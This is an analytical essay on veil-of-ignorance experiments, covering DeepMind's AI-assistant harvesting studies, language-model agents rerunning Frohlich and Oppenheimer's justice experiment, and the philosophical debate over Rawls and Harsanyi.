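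The researchers told each participant that he or she had been picked to choose the assistant's principle and that nobody else in the group would find out. Under the prioritarian principle, the assistant would help whichever players were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Under the maximisation principle, it would "collect as many trees as possible", which helped the members who were already ahead because the assistant could gather more where trees were dense. Bar charts showed how each principle would affect each field.

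The control group learned which field they had before they chose, while the veil group learned it afterwards. All participants then saw the harvest results and explained their choice in their own words. They expected their bonus to depend on the harvest, but the researchers paid everyone the maximum of £1.50.

In most of the studies, participants only read about the harvest and saw its results. In the third study, they played it as a video game, steering a figure around a field for a minute while the assistant moved between fields. Before choosing a principle, they watched short videos of the assistant following each one, instead of seeing bar charts.

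Across the five studies, 407 people, about one in six, failed a comprehension test. The results cover the other 2,101.

### How much difference the veil made

Weidinger and colleagues report the effect of the veil as an odds ratio. The odds of choosing a principle are the number of people who choose it divided by the number who don't. If *p*ᵥ is the share of the veil group who choose the prioritarian principle and *p*꜀ is the share of the control group, the odds ratio is

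$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_v/(1-p_v)}{p_c/(1-p_c)}$$

Suppose that 75 per cent of the veil group and 25 per cent of the control group choose the principle. The odds of choosing it are 3 to 1 in the veil group and 1 to 3 in the control group, so the odds ratio is 9, although the share choosing it is only three times as large in the veil group. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the veil made no difference.

| Study | What was special about it | People analysed | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
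|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | Basic version with more people | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | Playable game | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | Neutral labels for the principles | 196 | No significant effect | |

The first study's large figure is very imprecise. The second and third studies are a better guide because they had many more participants and the researchers registered their plans in advance. In both, the veil a little more than doubled the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle. If half of a control group chose it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent of the veil group did.

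The percentages are less clear. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary on DeepMind's website, has a chart in which almost 75 per cent of the veil group chose the prioritarian principle. The chart's written description gives the control group's figure as both almost 25 per cent and about half the veil group's, which can't both be right. The odds ratios also come from a model that adjusts for which field each control participant had, so they may not match odds ratios calculated directly from the percentages.

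The fourth study tested whether the veil works by making people consider others. Bots can't enjoy a bonus, so participants who knew they were playing with bots had nobody else to be fair to. The veil still made them more likely to choose the prioritarian principle, although the result barely reached statistical significance. They may have been protecting themselves against a bad field, or they may have applied a habit of fairness even where it benefited no one.

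In the fifth study, the researchers kept the bar charts but called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" to test whether the wording mattered. The veil no longer had a significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle in words before they reason about it morally. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may instead have aroused sympathy or hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The study was also small, so it does not prove that the veil had no effect with neutral labels.

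The pattern appeared in only four of the five versions of the game, but Gabriel and McKee say it appeared in all five. Dolan (2023) repeats their claim in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, a news report for PsyPost.

### Keeping the principle after the veil lifts

Weidinger and colleagues also tested reflective endorsement, choosing the same principle again after learning one's position. After participants explained their choice, the researchers randomly assigned each a new field and asked which principle they would want in another round. The most informative answers came from people whose original choice had helped them but would not help them in the new field. For example, someone might have chosen the prioritarian principle, received a sparse field, and then had to imagine having a dense one.

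In the first three studies, such people were more likely to keep their principle if they had originally chosen it behind the veil. The odds ratios were 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. The fourth and fifth studies found no significant difference. The second study was large enough to separate the two principles:

| Original choice | New field | Veil group who kept it | Control group who kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
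| Prioritarian | Dense | 66% | 30% |
| Maximisation | Sparse | 29% | 33% |

The veil therefore seems to have strengthened commitment only to the prioritarian principle. Most people who had chosen maximisation behind the veil abandoned it when they imagined having a sparse field.

This counts against the idea that people chose the prioritarian principle only as insurance. A person who knows they will have a dense field doesn't need insurance against a sparse one, yet two-thirds of the veil group kept the principle. But the extra round was hypothetical, so they lost nothing by keeping it. They had also just written down why they chose it, and may have wanted to appear consistent. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's spelling correctors, by contrast, paid real taxes before they ranked the principles again.

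The comparison with the control group has a less obvious problem. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 people always choose the principle they believe in, while the other 60 choose whichever pays them more once they know their field. Suppose also that each principle helps half of the fields. The test includes only people whose first choice helped them, which affects the two groups differently:

| | Control group | Veil group |
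|---|---|---|
| Committed people whose choice helped them | 20 | 20 |
| Self-interested people whose choice helped them | 60 | 30 |
| Share who keep their principle when it stops helping | 20 of 80 (25%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

In the control group, every self-interested person picks a principle that helps them, so all of them qualify for the test. Behind the veil, self-interested people can't match their choice to their field, so only about half qualify. The veil group therefore looks more committed even though the veil hasn't changed anyone's commitment. The odds of keeping the principle are 1 to 3 in the control group and 2 to 3 in the veil group. Under these assumptions, the odds ratio is 2 for any mixture of the two kinds of people.

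All three significant odds ratios are above 2, but the confidence intervals in the second and third studies include 2. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from who qualified for the test. This selection probably does not explain the whole effect, because it should also have made the veil group more likely to keep a maximisation choice, and in the second study that group was no more likely to do so.

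The third study provides weaker evidence on this point than its size suggests. Participants could harvest so well or so badly that their results did not match the rank of their field. Someone with a dense field, for example, could have the smallest harvest. Weidinger and colleagues therefore excluded 421 people from this part of the analysis, which left 286.

The paper connects reflective endorsement with Rawls's reflective equilibrium. But its test is closer to a brief check on whether people's choices are stable, since it does not ask them to weigh the principle against their other moral convictions.

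### Fairness or caution

To find out why people chose as they did, two raters read the participants' explanations and marked any that mentioned fairness, equality or something similar. The raters did not know which group each participant had been in. They agreed closely, and a third rater settled their disagreements. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes to risk and their politics.

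Mentions of fairness predicted the veil group's choices far better than anything else. In the first study, they accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices, by a standard approximate measure, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and 2.5 and 1.0 per cent for the two measures of political views. The veil group also mentioned fairness more often than the control group in four of the five studies, with odds ratios between 1.7 and 2.4. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that considerations of fairness influence choices behind the veil more than caution does.

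The gap between 51.2 and 6.5 per cent exaggerates the evidence for this conclusion. Participants gave their reasons after they had chosen and seen the results. Someone who has just told an assistant to help the most disadvantaged players can easily describe that as fair, whatever their motive. The explanation may simply restate the choice, so we should expect one to predict the other. Answers to general questions about risk are much less directly related to the decision.

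One participant explained that they didn't know which field they would get and so "figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". The raters would presumably have counted this as a mention of fairness. But the participant could have cared about the others, wanted to be safe, or found fairness attractive because they could not see how to gain by being unfair.

The fourth study gives another reason for doubt, because mentions of fairness still accounted for 29.8 per cent of the variation when participants knew that the other players were bots, compared with 8.9 per cent for attitudes to risk. People can evidently call a choice fair when it affects only themselves. In the fifth study, the veil made people mention fairness more often but did not significantly change which principle they chose, so talking about fairness did not reliably lead people to choose the prioritarian principle.

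Participants who mentioned fairness when explaining their choice behind the veil were also more likely to keep their principle when it stopped helping them. The odds ratios were 7.6, 4.8 and 3.3 in the first three studies, though the first figure comes from only 27 people. This suggests that participants meant what they wrote, but writing that a choice was fair could itself have made them reluctant to reverse it moments later.

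A private gamble with the same payoffs, like those used by Hörisch and by Heufer and colleagues, would have been a better test. The researchers could also have asked some participants for their reasons before they chose, or asked people with no field of their own to choose for others.

### Why this is not a victory for the difference principle

Most of the veil group chose to help the worst-off, but their options did not include a floor constraint, the principle Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose most often.

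An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the assistant has time to collect either 6 trees in the two sparse fields or 12 in the two dense ones, and can also split its time between them. The table gives the final harvest in each field.

| Principle | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the assistant | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Prioritarian | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7.5 |
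| Floor constraint of 4 trees | 4 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 8.5 |
| Maximisation | 2 | 4 | 14 | 16 | 9 |

If the only choices are the prioritarian and maximisation principles, anyone with a coefficient of risk aversion above about 0.65, which is fairly modest, will choose the prioritarian one, even if they care only about their own harvest. Someone with a coefficient of 0.8 would prefer the floor constraint to both if it were available. So a vote for the prioritarian principle could come from a follower of Rawls, a moderately cautious follower of Harsanyi, or someone who wants only a guaranteed minimum.

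Weidinger and colleagues describe Harsanyi as predicting that people will maximise the overall return. This confuses payoffs with utility, as the earlier experiments did. They do recognise that the list of options was short and recommend testing principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with maximisation, as well as principles of equality such as giving everyone the same amount of help.

The game's prioritarian principle also differs from the difference principle because it directs help to the players who start with the least, whereas the difference principle is about how well the worst-off person ends up. In the playable version, the assistant mainly helped the two sparser fields. The two principles could conflict if a player with a dense field harvested very little.

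The odds ratios only show that people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off than people who knew their position. In the control group, a player with a dense field had a selfish reason to choose maximisation, and hiding the fields removes that reason. If the veil reduces self-serving choices, we would therefore expect a shift towards the worst-off. Bjerk's participants also moved away from self-serving extremes when they did not know their earnings, but few wanted complete redistribution.

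Participants also chose alone, without hearing objections, negotiating over a minimum or having to find a principle that three other people would accept. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's discussions, more than half of the people whose initial first choice was maximising the floor changed their minds. Some of DeepMind's participants might have done the same after talking to someone who preferred a larger total.

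### From a game to rules for real AI

Because the helper was always an AI, the studies can't show whether people want different principles for AI than they would for a human helper or a tax. An experiment could test this by changing only the description of the helper. People sometimes care who or what makes a decision. Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, found that more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for deciding how to redistribute money. However, those participants did not choose which principle the decider would follow.

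In related research on rules for AI, participants in Bruno et al. judged particular dilemmas about self-driving cars from behind two kinds of veil. DeepMind's researchers preferred principles because the public can understand and debate them more easily than a large set of verdicts on individual cases, and because those verdicts may conflict.

*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports studies in the United States and the United Kingdom in which people judged trade-offs in the use of AI for social welfare. The researchers told each participant to answer as someone who claims benefits or as someone who doesn't, rather than hiding people's positions. In the UK study, some participants also earned a small bonus for accurately predicting the other group's answers. A prediction test like this could be a useful addition to a veil, because a person who imagines that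 they might turn out to be a claimant still has to know what claimants want, just as Harsanyi's chooser has to know whether the students like fish. This was easy in the harvesting game, since everyone presumably wanted more trees.

Computer scientists often define a fair algorithm statistically, for example by how often it wrongly flags members of different groups. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, ask whether someone behind a veil would choose such criteria, and argue that the two approaches are fundamentally different. Someone behind a veil cares how well they might fare in each position, which equal error rates don't show, since an algorithm could treat both groups equally badly. People's choices might therefore be much harder to interpret if researchers offered them statistical criteria instead of harvests.

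It is also unclear which AI systems Rawls's principles apply to. He meant them for society's basic structure, the main institutions that shape people's rights and prospects. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI has become part of this structure where it helps decide who gets parole, welfare, housing or a loan. An assistant that helps four people gather trees or drafts one person's emails has no such role. Private companies build many of these systems, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that scholars disagree about whether such companies belong to the basic structure. Someone could reasonably want a welfare agency's AI to give priority to the worst-off while wanting their own assistant to work for them. Gabriel's original proposal allowed for this, since he expected people behind a veil to choose different principles for different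 kinds of AI.

In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call the experiments a proof of concept with a relatively small number of British participants, and say that society needs democratically legitimate ways of choosing principles for AI. They still consider priority for the worst-off a good starting point. They and McKee also told Dolan that they would like to see the experiment repeated in other countries and with other uses of AI.

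Gabriel has since put more emphasis on fair procedures in general. In a 2025 talk, *A Matter of Principle?*, he argued that telling AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when people have competing claims. He proposed aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly recommends principles that result from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse. The harvesting game had a veil but no deliberation, so it tested only one possible part of such a process.

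Choosing a principle fairly does not ensure that an AI system will follow it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that agreement on a procedure does not remove other sources of misalignment. This problem could not arise in DeepMind's playable game, because the assistant followed one of four prepared routes for whichever principle the participant had chosen.

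## Language models in the participants' place

Deck and colleagues put groups of language models through Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, and most of the groups chose a floor constraint, as most groups of students had. Among groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, 29 of 33 did so, compared with 23 of 34 groups of people. But groups of Chinese models chose to maximise the floor almost as often as they chose a floor constraint.

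### Rebuilding the experiment

The researchers based their version on the 34 standard sessions and kept the main steps. The AI participants, called agents, ranked the four principles, made four individual choices, and then tried to agree on one principle as a group.

Each agent was a language model with a persona, a written instruction to behave like a college student. Language models don't remember earlier exchanges unless the prompt includes them, so the program gave each agent a prompt containing its name, persona, and bank balance, the current stage of the experiment, and a memory that the agent managed itself within a length limit. During the group stage, the prompt also included what the other agents had said.

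Students had talked freely, but the agents took turns in a random order, normally for at most ten rounds. In each round, the program prompted every agent to assess the situation privately and say whether it wanted to call a vote. Agents then voted by secret ballot. They could not suggest their own principles. Deck and colleagues justify this restriction by saying that no new principles emerged in the original study, but three of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, in the sessions with paid work, combined a floor with a range constraint.

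The payoffs were symbolic. When an agent drew an income class, the program changed the bank balance in its prompt. For the group stage, which was supposed to have higher stakes, the researchers multiplied the original payoffs by a random number between 2 and 6. A student with a bad draw went home with less money, but the agents had no real money to lose, so an agent that argued for a floor as insurance was playing a role.

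The researchers also dropped the comprehension test because they thought the prompts made it unnecessary. Students often failed that test on the first attempt. Without it, we can't tell whether an agent that chose a surprising principle preferred it or misunderstood it.

The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. The researchers then repeated the experiment with three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni) and three other American ones (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast from xAI). Finally, they returned to Gemini and wrote the personas in English, Mandarin or Spanish. These are the numbers of groups that chose each principle:

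| Participants | Floor constraint | Maximise floor | Maximise average | Range constraint | No agreement | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| Gemini, English personas | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Gemini, Mandarin personas | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
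| Gemini, Spanish personas | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

### Did AI groups agree more often than people?

Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups agree more often than human groups and concentrate more heavily on one principle. In the main comparison, 9 per cent of AI groups failed to agree, compared with 21 per cent of human groups. But all seven human failures came from Warsaw, where the experimenters ended the session at the first impasse. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's tables make it possible to separate the Warsaw groups from the others:

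| Groups | Number | Reached agreement | Chose a floor constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American students | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Warsaw students | 20 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemini agents | 33 | 30 | 29 |

The North American students did better than the agents on both counts, and all the other North American groups that needed unanimity also agreed. The figures therefore don't support the claim that AI groups agree more often. They mostly show that people are less likely to agree when an experimenter stops the discussion. The agents had a limit too, of ten rounds, and some of the three groups that failed might have agreed with more time.

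Deck and colleagues say that the human discussions had no time limit and were mainly in English. But the 20 Warsaw groups did have a time limit, and because they made up more than half of the human sample, it is doubtful that the discussions were mainly in English. Even without these problems, a gap in agreement as large as the one they report would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time.

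The claim that agents are more alike than people has better support. After the discussion, agents' individual rankings clustered more tightly around the group's choice than students' rankings did. Students also made more varied choices when Frohlich and Oppenheimer changed the experiment. Across all the North American sessions, 79 per cent of groups chose a floor constraint, but some of those groups faced losses and larger spreads that the agents never did.

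Some of this uniformity comes from the design. Students differ in their families, politics and plans, while three closely related Gemini models played every participant in all 33 groups. The researchers added variety by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most likely next word each time, so two agents with the same prompt should give nearly the same answer. Eleven groups at that setting therefore provide much less information than eleven groups of different people would.

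### What changed with the model and the language

Fourteen of the 33 groups that ran on Chinese models chose to maximise the floor, compared with four of the 33 that ran on the other American models. If the groups were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 1 per cent of the time. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, only one of 81 groups made this choice.

This gap does not establish a difference between Chinese and American values. Gemini is also American, and none of the groups in its main run maximised the floor. The published results combine the three models in each set, so one unusual model could account for much of the gap. The models also differ in size and purpose. For example, xAI designed Grok Code Fast 1 for programming.

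The Chinese models probably leaned towards Rawls's principle because of their training rather than the language of the prompts. When Gemini agents had Mandarin personas, only one of 34 groups chose to maximise the floor and 27 chose a floor constraint, much as in English.

Deck and colleagues report which principle each group chose but not how high it set the floor. As with the students, setting the floor high enough amounts to maximising it. The Gemini and Chinese groups may therefore have been closer together or further apart than their votes suggest.

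With Spanish personas, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four of 34 in English. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if the groups were independent. But 17 of the 19 Spanish groups that did agree chose a floor constraint. Spanish-language agents' rankings were more varied both before and after the discussion. Some of the groups that failed may have agreed on a floor but not on its size, because the results don't distinguish that from failing to agree on a principle.

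The researchers do not know why Spanish made a difference. They cite earlier work by Yan Leng in which Spanish and French prompts made models' loss aversion more like people's than English and Chinese prompts did. The conclusion of a single-language experiment would have depended on the language, because the agents agreed easily in English but often failed to agree in Spanish.

### Had the models already seen the result?

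Other researchers have often cited Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results, so Gemini's training text very likely included descriptions of the experiment and its outcome. Deck and colleagues kept the original four principles and most of the original figures, which would make the experiment easy to recognise. A model could then choose a floor constraint because those descriptions usually report that outcome.

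Deck and colleagues say that training shapes a model's moral judgements, but they neither discuss nor test whether the models had learned this result. The match between Gemini and the students is therefore weak evidence that the two reason alike about justice.

The Chinese models' choices do not rule out this explanation. Writing about the original position contains two well-known answers, Rawls's difference principle and the floor constraint from the experiments, and a model could repeat either one. It might repeat the difference principle when the prompt resembles a philosophy textbook and the floor constraint when the prompt resembles a laboratory study.

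One way to test for memory is to change an experiment so that the familiar answer no longer pays. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts the offer or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but people still turn down some low offers. In the altered version, the second player received 40 points for rejecting. If *x* is the offer, a player who wants the most points should follow this rule:

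$$\text{reject if }x<40,\qquad \text{accept if }x>40$$

Only one of 12 models, R1-Distill, followed it closely. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting either would have paid 40. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorized cutoff, since people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting it would have paid 40.

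The 12 models were fairly small and could run on one consumer graphics card. Only R1-Distill had special training in reasoning, so stronger reasoning models might pass the test more often. The results show that a model can give a human-looking answer without working out the payoffs, but they don't show that Gemini did so in the experiment on justice.

An experimenter could test whether language models weigh the options or repeat the published result by changing the incomes on offer. In the first of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's paid situations, for example, the distribution with the highest floor has the lowest average income. If the experimenter changed the figures so that choosing the highest floor barely reduced average income, models that weigh this loss should become more willing to maximise the floor, while models that repeat the published result should keep choosing a floor constraint.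 The experimenter could also ask the models, outside the experiment, whether they recognise it. Bin Tareaf used a similar question.

### Agreement without persuasion

Agents may agree because they started with the same tendencies, not because one convinced another. Bin Tareaf found evidence of this in a game where 24 agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a name from a list of ten. Ten of the 12 models usually reached a shared name, as people do, but every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement every time, but took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long.

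The agents in the first version needed less negotiation because they shared a preference for certain names. Agents in Deck and colleagues' experiment may likewise share a preference for the floor constraint before the discussion begins. A vote without discussion would show how much the discussion contributed. Giving each agent the principles in a different order would show whether the order of the list helped them agree.

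Discussion can also change models' judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical agents discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds. With all six models, the groups became more willing than a single agent to approve of breaking a moral rule for a greater benefit. Human groups show a similar shift, but the factors that explain it in people mostly did not explain it in the models. So if a group of agents votes the same way as a human group, that does not show that the agents deliberated as people do.

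Bin Tareaf's comparison of models with human results over several rounds supports the same point. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, eight of 11 models started with contributions close to people's. People usually contribute less as the game continues, but most of the models contributed more, and none matched the human level in the last round.

Small changes in a prompt can affect a model's choices as much as the subject of the experiment does. Swapping the order of two possible actions, without changing the words or payoffs, lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes of this kind had a significant effect in only eight of 71 comparisons, but an experimenter can't tell in advance which changes will have one. Deck and colleagues varied the models, languages and temperature but did not report testing the principles in a different order.

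*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) shows how a prompt's wording can mislead researchers. An earlier study had found that GPT-4o seldom gave utilitarian answers to the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The prompt asked "Should I...?", and GPT-4o was often refusing to give advice rather than expressing a moral commitment. When Himmelreich asked whether the action was morally permissible, GPT-4o usually gave the utilitarian answer, as did the three other OpenAI models in the study. The 15 Spanish groups that failed to agree may also have done so for reasons other than moral disagreement, so researchers should read their transcripts before treating the failures as evidence of it.

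### Dividing goods without a list of principles

The agents in the justice experiment chose from four principles that the researchers had written. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models can behave differently when they have to work out a fair division themselves. Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro problems that people had answered in a 2007 study. There was no veil, and the model usually divided goods among other people as an outsider. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may answer differently.

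One of Hosseini and Khanna's examples shows how several ideas of fairness can conflict. Two people want three objects that can't be split. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Aim | First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Object 3 | Object 1 | 35 and 35 |
| Maximin | Object 1 | Objects 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 |
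| Largest total | Objects 1 and 3 | Object 2 | 80 and 40 |
| No envy | Object 1 | Object 2 | 45 and 40 |

A division is free of envy if nobody would rather have the other person's share. The equal division fails this test, because the first person prefers object 1 to object 3. So does the maximin division, because the first person values objects 2 and 3 together at 55. Two of the divisions leave an object unused.

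People in the 2007 study often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did unless it was also free of envy. They used maximin mostly to choose between divisions that were already free of envy. However, when Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of finished divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal one. Without the menu, the models may have failed to find the equal division, since finding it takes more calculation than recognising it.

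The results from the 29 Gemini groups call for caution, because an agent that votes for a floor constraint on a list might not produce one if asked to divide incomes from scratch. The models in Hosseini and Khanna's study tended to aim for the largest total when they were not instructed to be fair. Most student groups still chose a floor constraint when their instructions did not mention justice, but agents might not do the same.

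### Can a model take everyone's point of view?

Some writers hope that models could choose better than people. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that people behind a veil still have a lifetime of experience as rich or poor, men or women. A language model has no class, family or childhood to forget, and its training text describes many kinds of lives. Neuman suggests that a model might therefore approach impartiality by combining points of view instead of removing them as Rawls did, and calls this a "view from everywhere".

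Neuman presents this as a hypothesis. Training text overrepresents people who write and publish a lot, and companies then train their models to give answers that sound fair and inoffensive. When a model recommends helping the poor, the wording of its answer can't show whether it is applying the difference principle, averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the views of educated professionals, or giving the kind of answer its developers rewarded.

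Gemini and the Chinese models made different choices, which counts against the idea that each model combines all human points of view into a single view from everywhere. If they did, we would expect them to agree more closely. Having no social position is also only half of what Rawls required. His parties want to do well for themselves, whereas a model with nothing to gain or lose is more like an outside judge.

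A prompt can also give a model a position. When Hosseini and Khanna told models that they were among the people receiving goods, all four models' answers changed, while the same role had no significant effect on people's answers. Deck and colleagues gave every agent a name, a student persona and a bank balance, so their agents also chose from particular positions.

Neuman proposes experiments that could test the idea, but the essay reports no results. Researchers would give a model the same choice with no identity, with an assigned identity such as a rich employer or a poor worker, and behind a veil. One version of the veil, like Harsanyi's, would give the model an equal chance of being each person, and another, like Rawls's, would give no odds. Invented groups with names such as Orins and Belans would prevent the model from relying on what it has read about real ones. They could also compare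 a model before and after its developers trained it to be helpful and harmless, to find out which stage of training produced its view of justice.

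## What laboratory choices show about the hypothetical choice and about simulating it

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argued that when groups keep agreeing on a principle behind an approximate veil, this is evidence that the principle is just, and not only that students prefer it. If they are right, anyone can cite the experiments against Rawls and Harsanyi, and a good enough computer simulation might produce similar evidence.

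### From the laboratory to the ideal

Their argument has three steps:

1. Any principle that people would accept unanimously under ideal conditions of impartiality is a valid principle of justice.
2. The experiments approximate those conditions.
3. So any principle that groups accept unanimously in the experiments has a claim to be a valid principle of justice.

A companion argument is that if a principle can't win substantial support in the laboratory, we may presume it is not valid. Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit that both arguments have "big loopholes", since a better approximation of the original position could overturn a result.

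Taken literally, the conclusion gives each of the four principles a claim to be valid, because each won unanimous agreement in at least one group, yet the principles often select different distributions. The floor constraint stands out because 63 of 81 groups chose it. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer say that a principle would have an "unassailable claim" if every set of people chose it under all such conditions, and 18 groups did not choose the floor constraint.

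Rawls would also accept the first step only provisionally. If the agreed principle clashed with his firmest convictions about justice, he might change his description of the conditions instead of accepting the principle.

### Testing without a perfect vacuum

Frohlich and Oppenheimer defend the second step by comparing their work with testing a law of motion that holds exactly only in a vacuum. Nobody can produce a perfect vacuum, but physicists can test the law in an imperfect one and use other theories to allow for the remaining air. Similarly, predictions about the original position should become more accurate as laboratory conditions come closer to it. Rawls had hoped for a "moral geometry", and they call their own subject the "physics of morals".

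The physicist has an advantage that they lack. If an object of mass *m* falls at speed *v* through air of density *ρ*, its acceleration is roughly

$$a=g-\frac{c\rho v^2}{m}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *c* depends on the object's size and shape. At a given speed, pumping out half the air halves the difference between *a* and *g*. After a few measurements, the physicist can work out what would happen with no air at all.

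Nobody has a similar scale for measuring how much five students in Maryland differ from Rawls's parties. A change may also bring an experiment closer to the ideal in one respect and further from it in another. A larger group, for instance, is more like a society but will find it harder to agree.

Even when experimenters change only the stakes, the results may not reveal a trend. Suppose option A gives an even chance of 10 or 30 units, and option B an even chance of 14 or 18. Each unit is worth one unit of utility, but anyone who has to live on fewer than 12 units falls into poverty and loses another 20 units of utility.

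| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility when poverty is impossible | 20 | 16 |
| Average utility when fewer than 12 units means poverty | 10 | 16 |

People who maximise expected utility would choose option B if their livelihoods depended on the outcome. In the laboratory, they will choose option A whether a unit is worth ten cents or a dollar, because neither payoff could make them poor. An experimenter who raised the stakes tenfold would therefore see no shift towards option B and might wrongly conclude that stakes don't matter. This is a serious problem for the comparison with physics, because Rawls's case for maximin relies on outcomes that people could hardly bear.

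Hiding the odds more thoroughly and widening the spread of incomes both brought the experiments closer to Rawls's conditions, but neither made groups more likely to maximise the lowest income. Defenders of Rawls who attribute the failure of maximin to the laboratory setting should therefore say which missing condition would have changed the result.

### Imagined parties and real students

A defender of Rawls can object that nobody could recruit his parties for an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the original position as a point of view that we adopt by imagining ourselves as free and equal persons, and Rawls stipulates what these persons know and want. A student who votes for an income floor because she pities the poor, or against one because she enjoys gambling, does not fit those stipulations, so her vote does not refute a claim about what the parties would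 choose.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that the central question is empirical, because Rawls and Harsanyi each claim that people would agree on a particular principle under certain conditions, and researchers can test such claims. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also quote Hare, who argued that if the stated conditions don't logically determine the choice, it remains open unless the philosopher covertly settles it with their own "prejudices or intuitions". Rawls conceded that his argument fell short of a deduction.

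Philosophers still disagree about what the conditions of the original position imply. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even if they had no probabilities to work with. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson's models beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group.

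In *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2017), Lara Buchak draws on recent decision theory to reach a different conclusion, that everyone's interests matter but those of the worse-off matter more. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman objects that Buchak's defence needs a version of Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances, which he considers untenable.

These disputes support Hare's complaint that something besides the stated conditions determines the answer, but they don't show that students' preferences should determine it instead. It is unclear why five undergraduates' intuitions should have special authority if Rawls's have none. Frohlich and Oppenheimer could answer that a wide range of people is less likely to share one thinker's blind spots, but their own participants were nearly all students.

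The researchers tried to check whether students' prospects had affected the results by asking participants what incomes they would find acceptable later in life. The answers did not predict which principle participants preferred. They still wanted to know whether successful entrepreneurs would choose differently and whether the results would hold in Eastern and aboriginal cultures.

A worldwide sample would test a broader claim than the one Rawls was making by 1985. In his article of that year, *Justice As Fairness*, he leaves open whether his conception of justice suits societies with different histories and social conditions. If people in such a society rejected the difference principle, that would count against treating the principle as universal, but not clearly against Rawls's own claim.

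The size of the groups matters as well. Five people may come to trust each other in a way that a larger group would not. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people contribute more readily to a common effort in small groups. Frohlich and Oppenheimer disputed this in 1971, and they say that later experiments did not resolve the question. Unanimity, at least, must become harder. If each member independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a compromise, the chance that everyone accepts it is

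$$0.99^{5}\approx 0.95,\qquad 0.99^{100}\approx 0.37,\qquad 0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

These figures are only illustrative, because members of real groups influence one another. But they show that agreement among five people is weak evidence of whether a whole society would agree.

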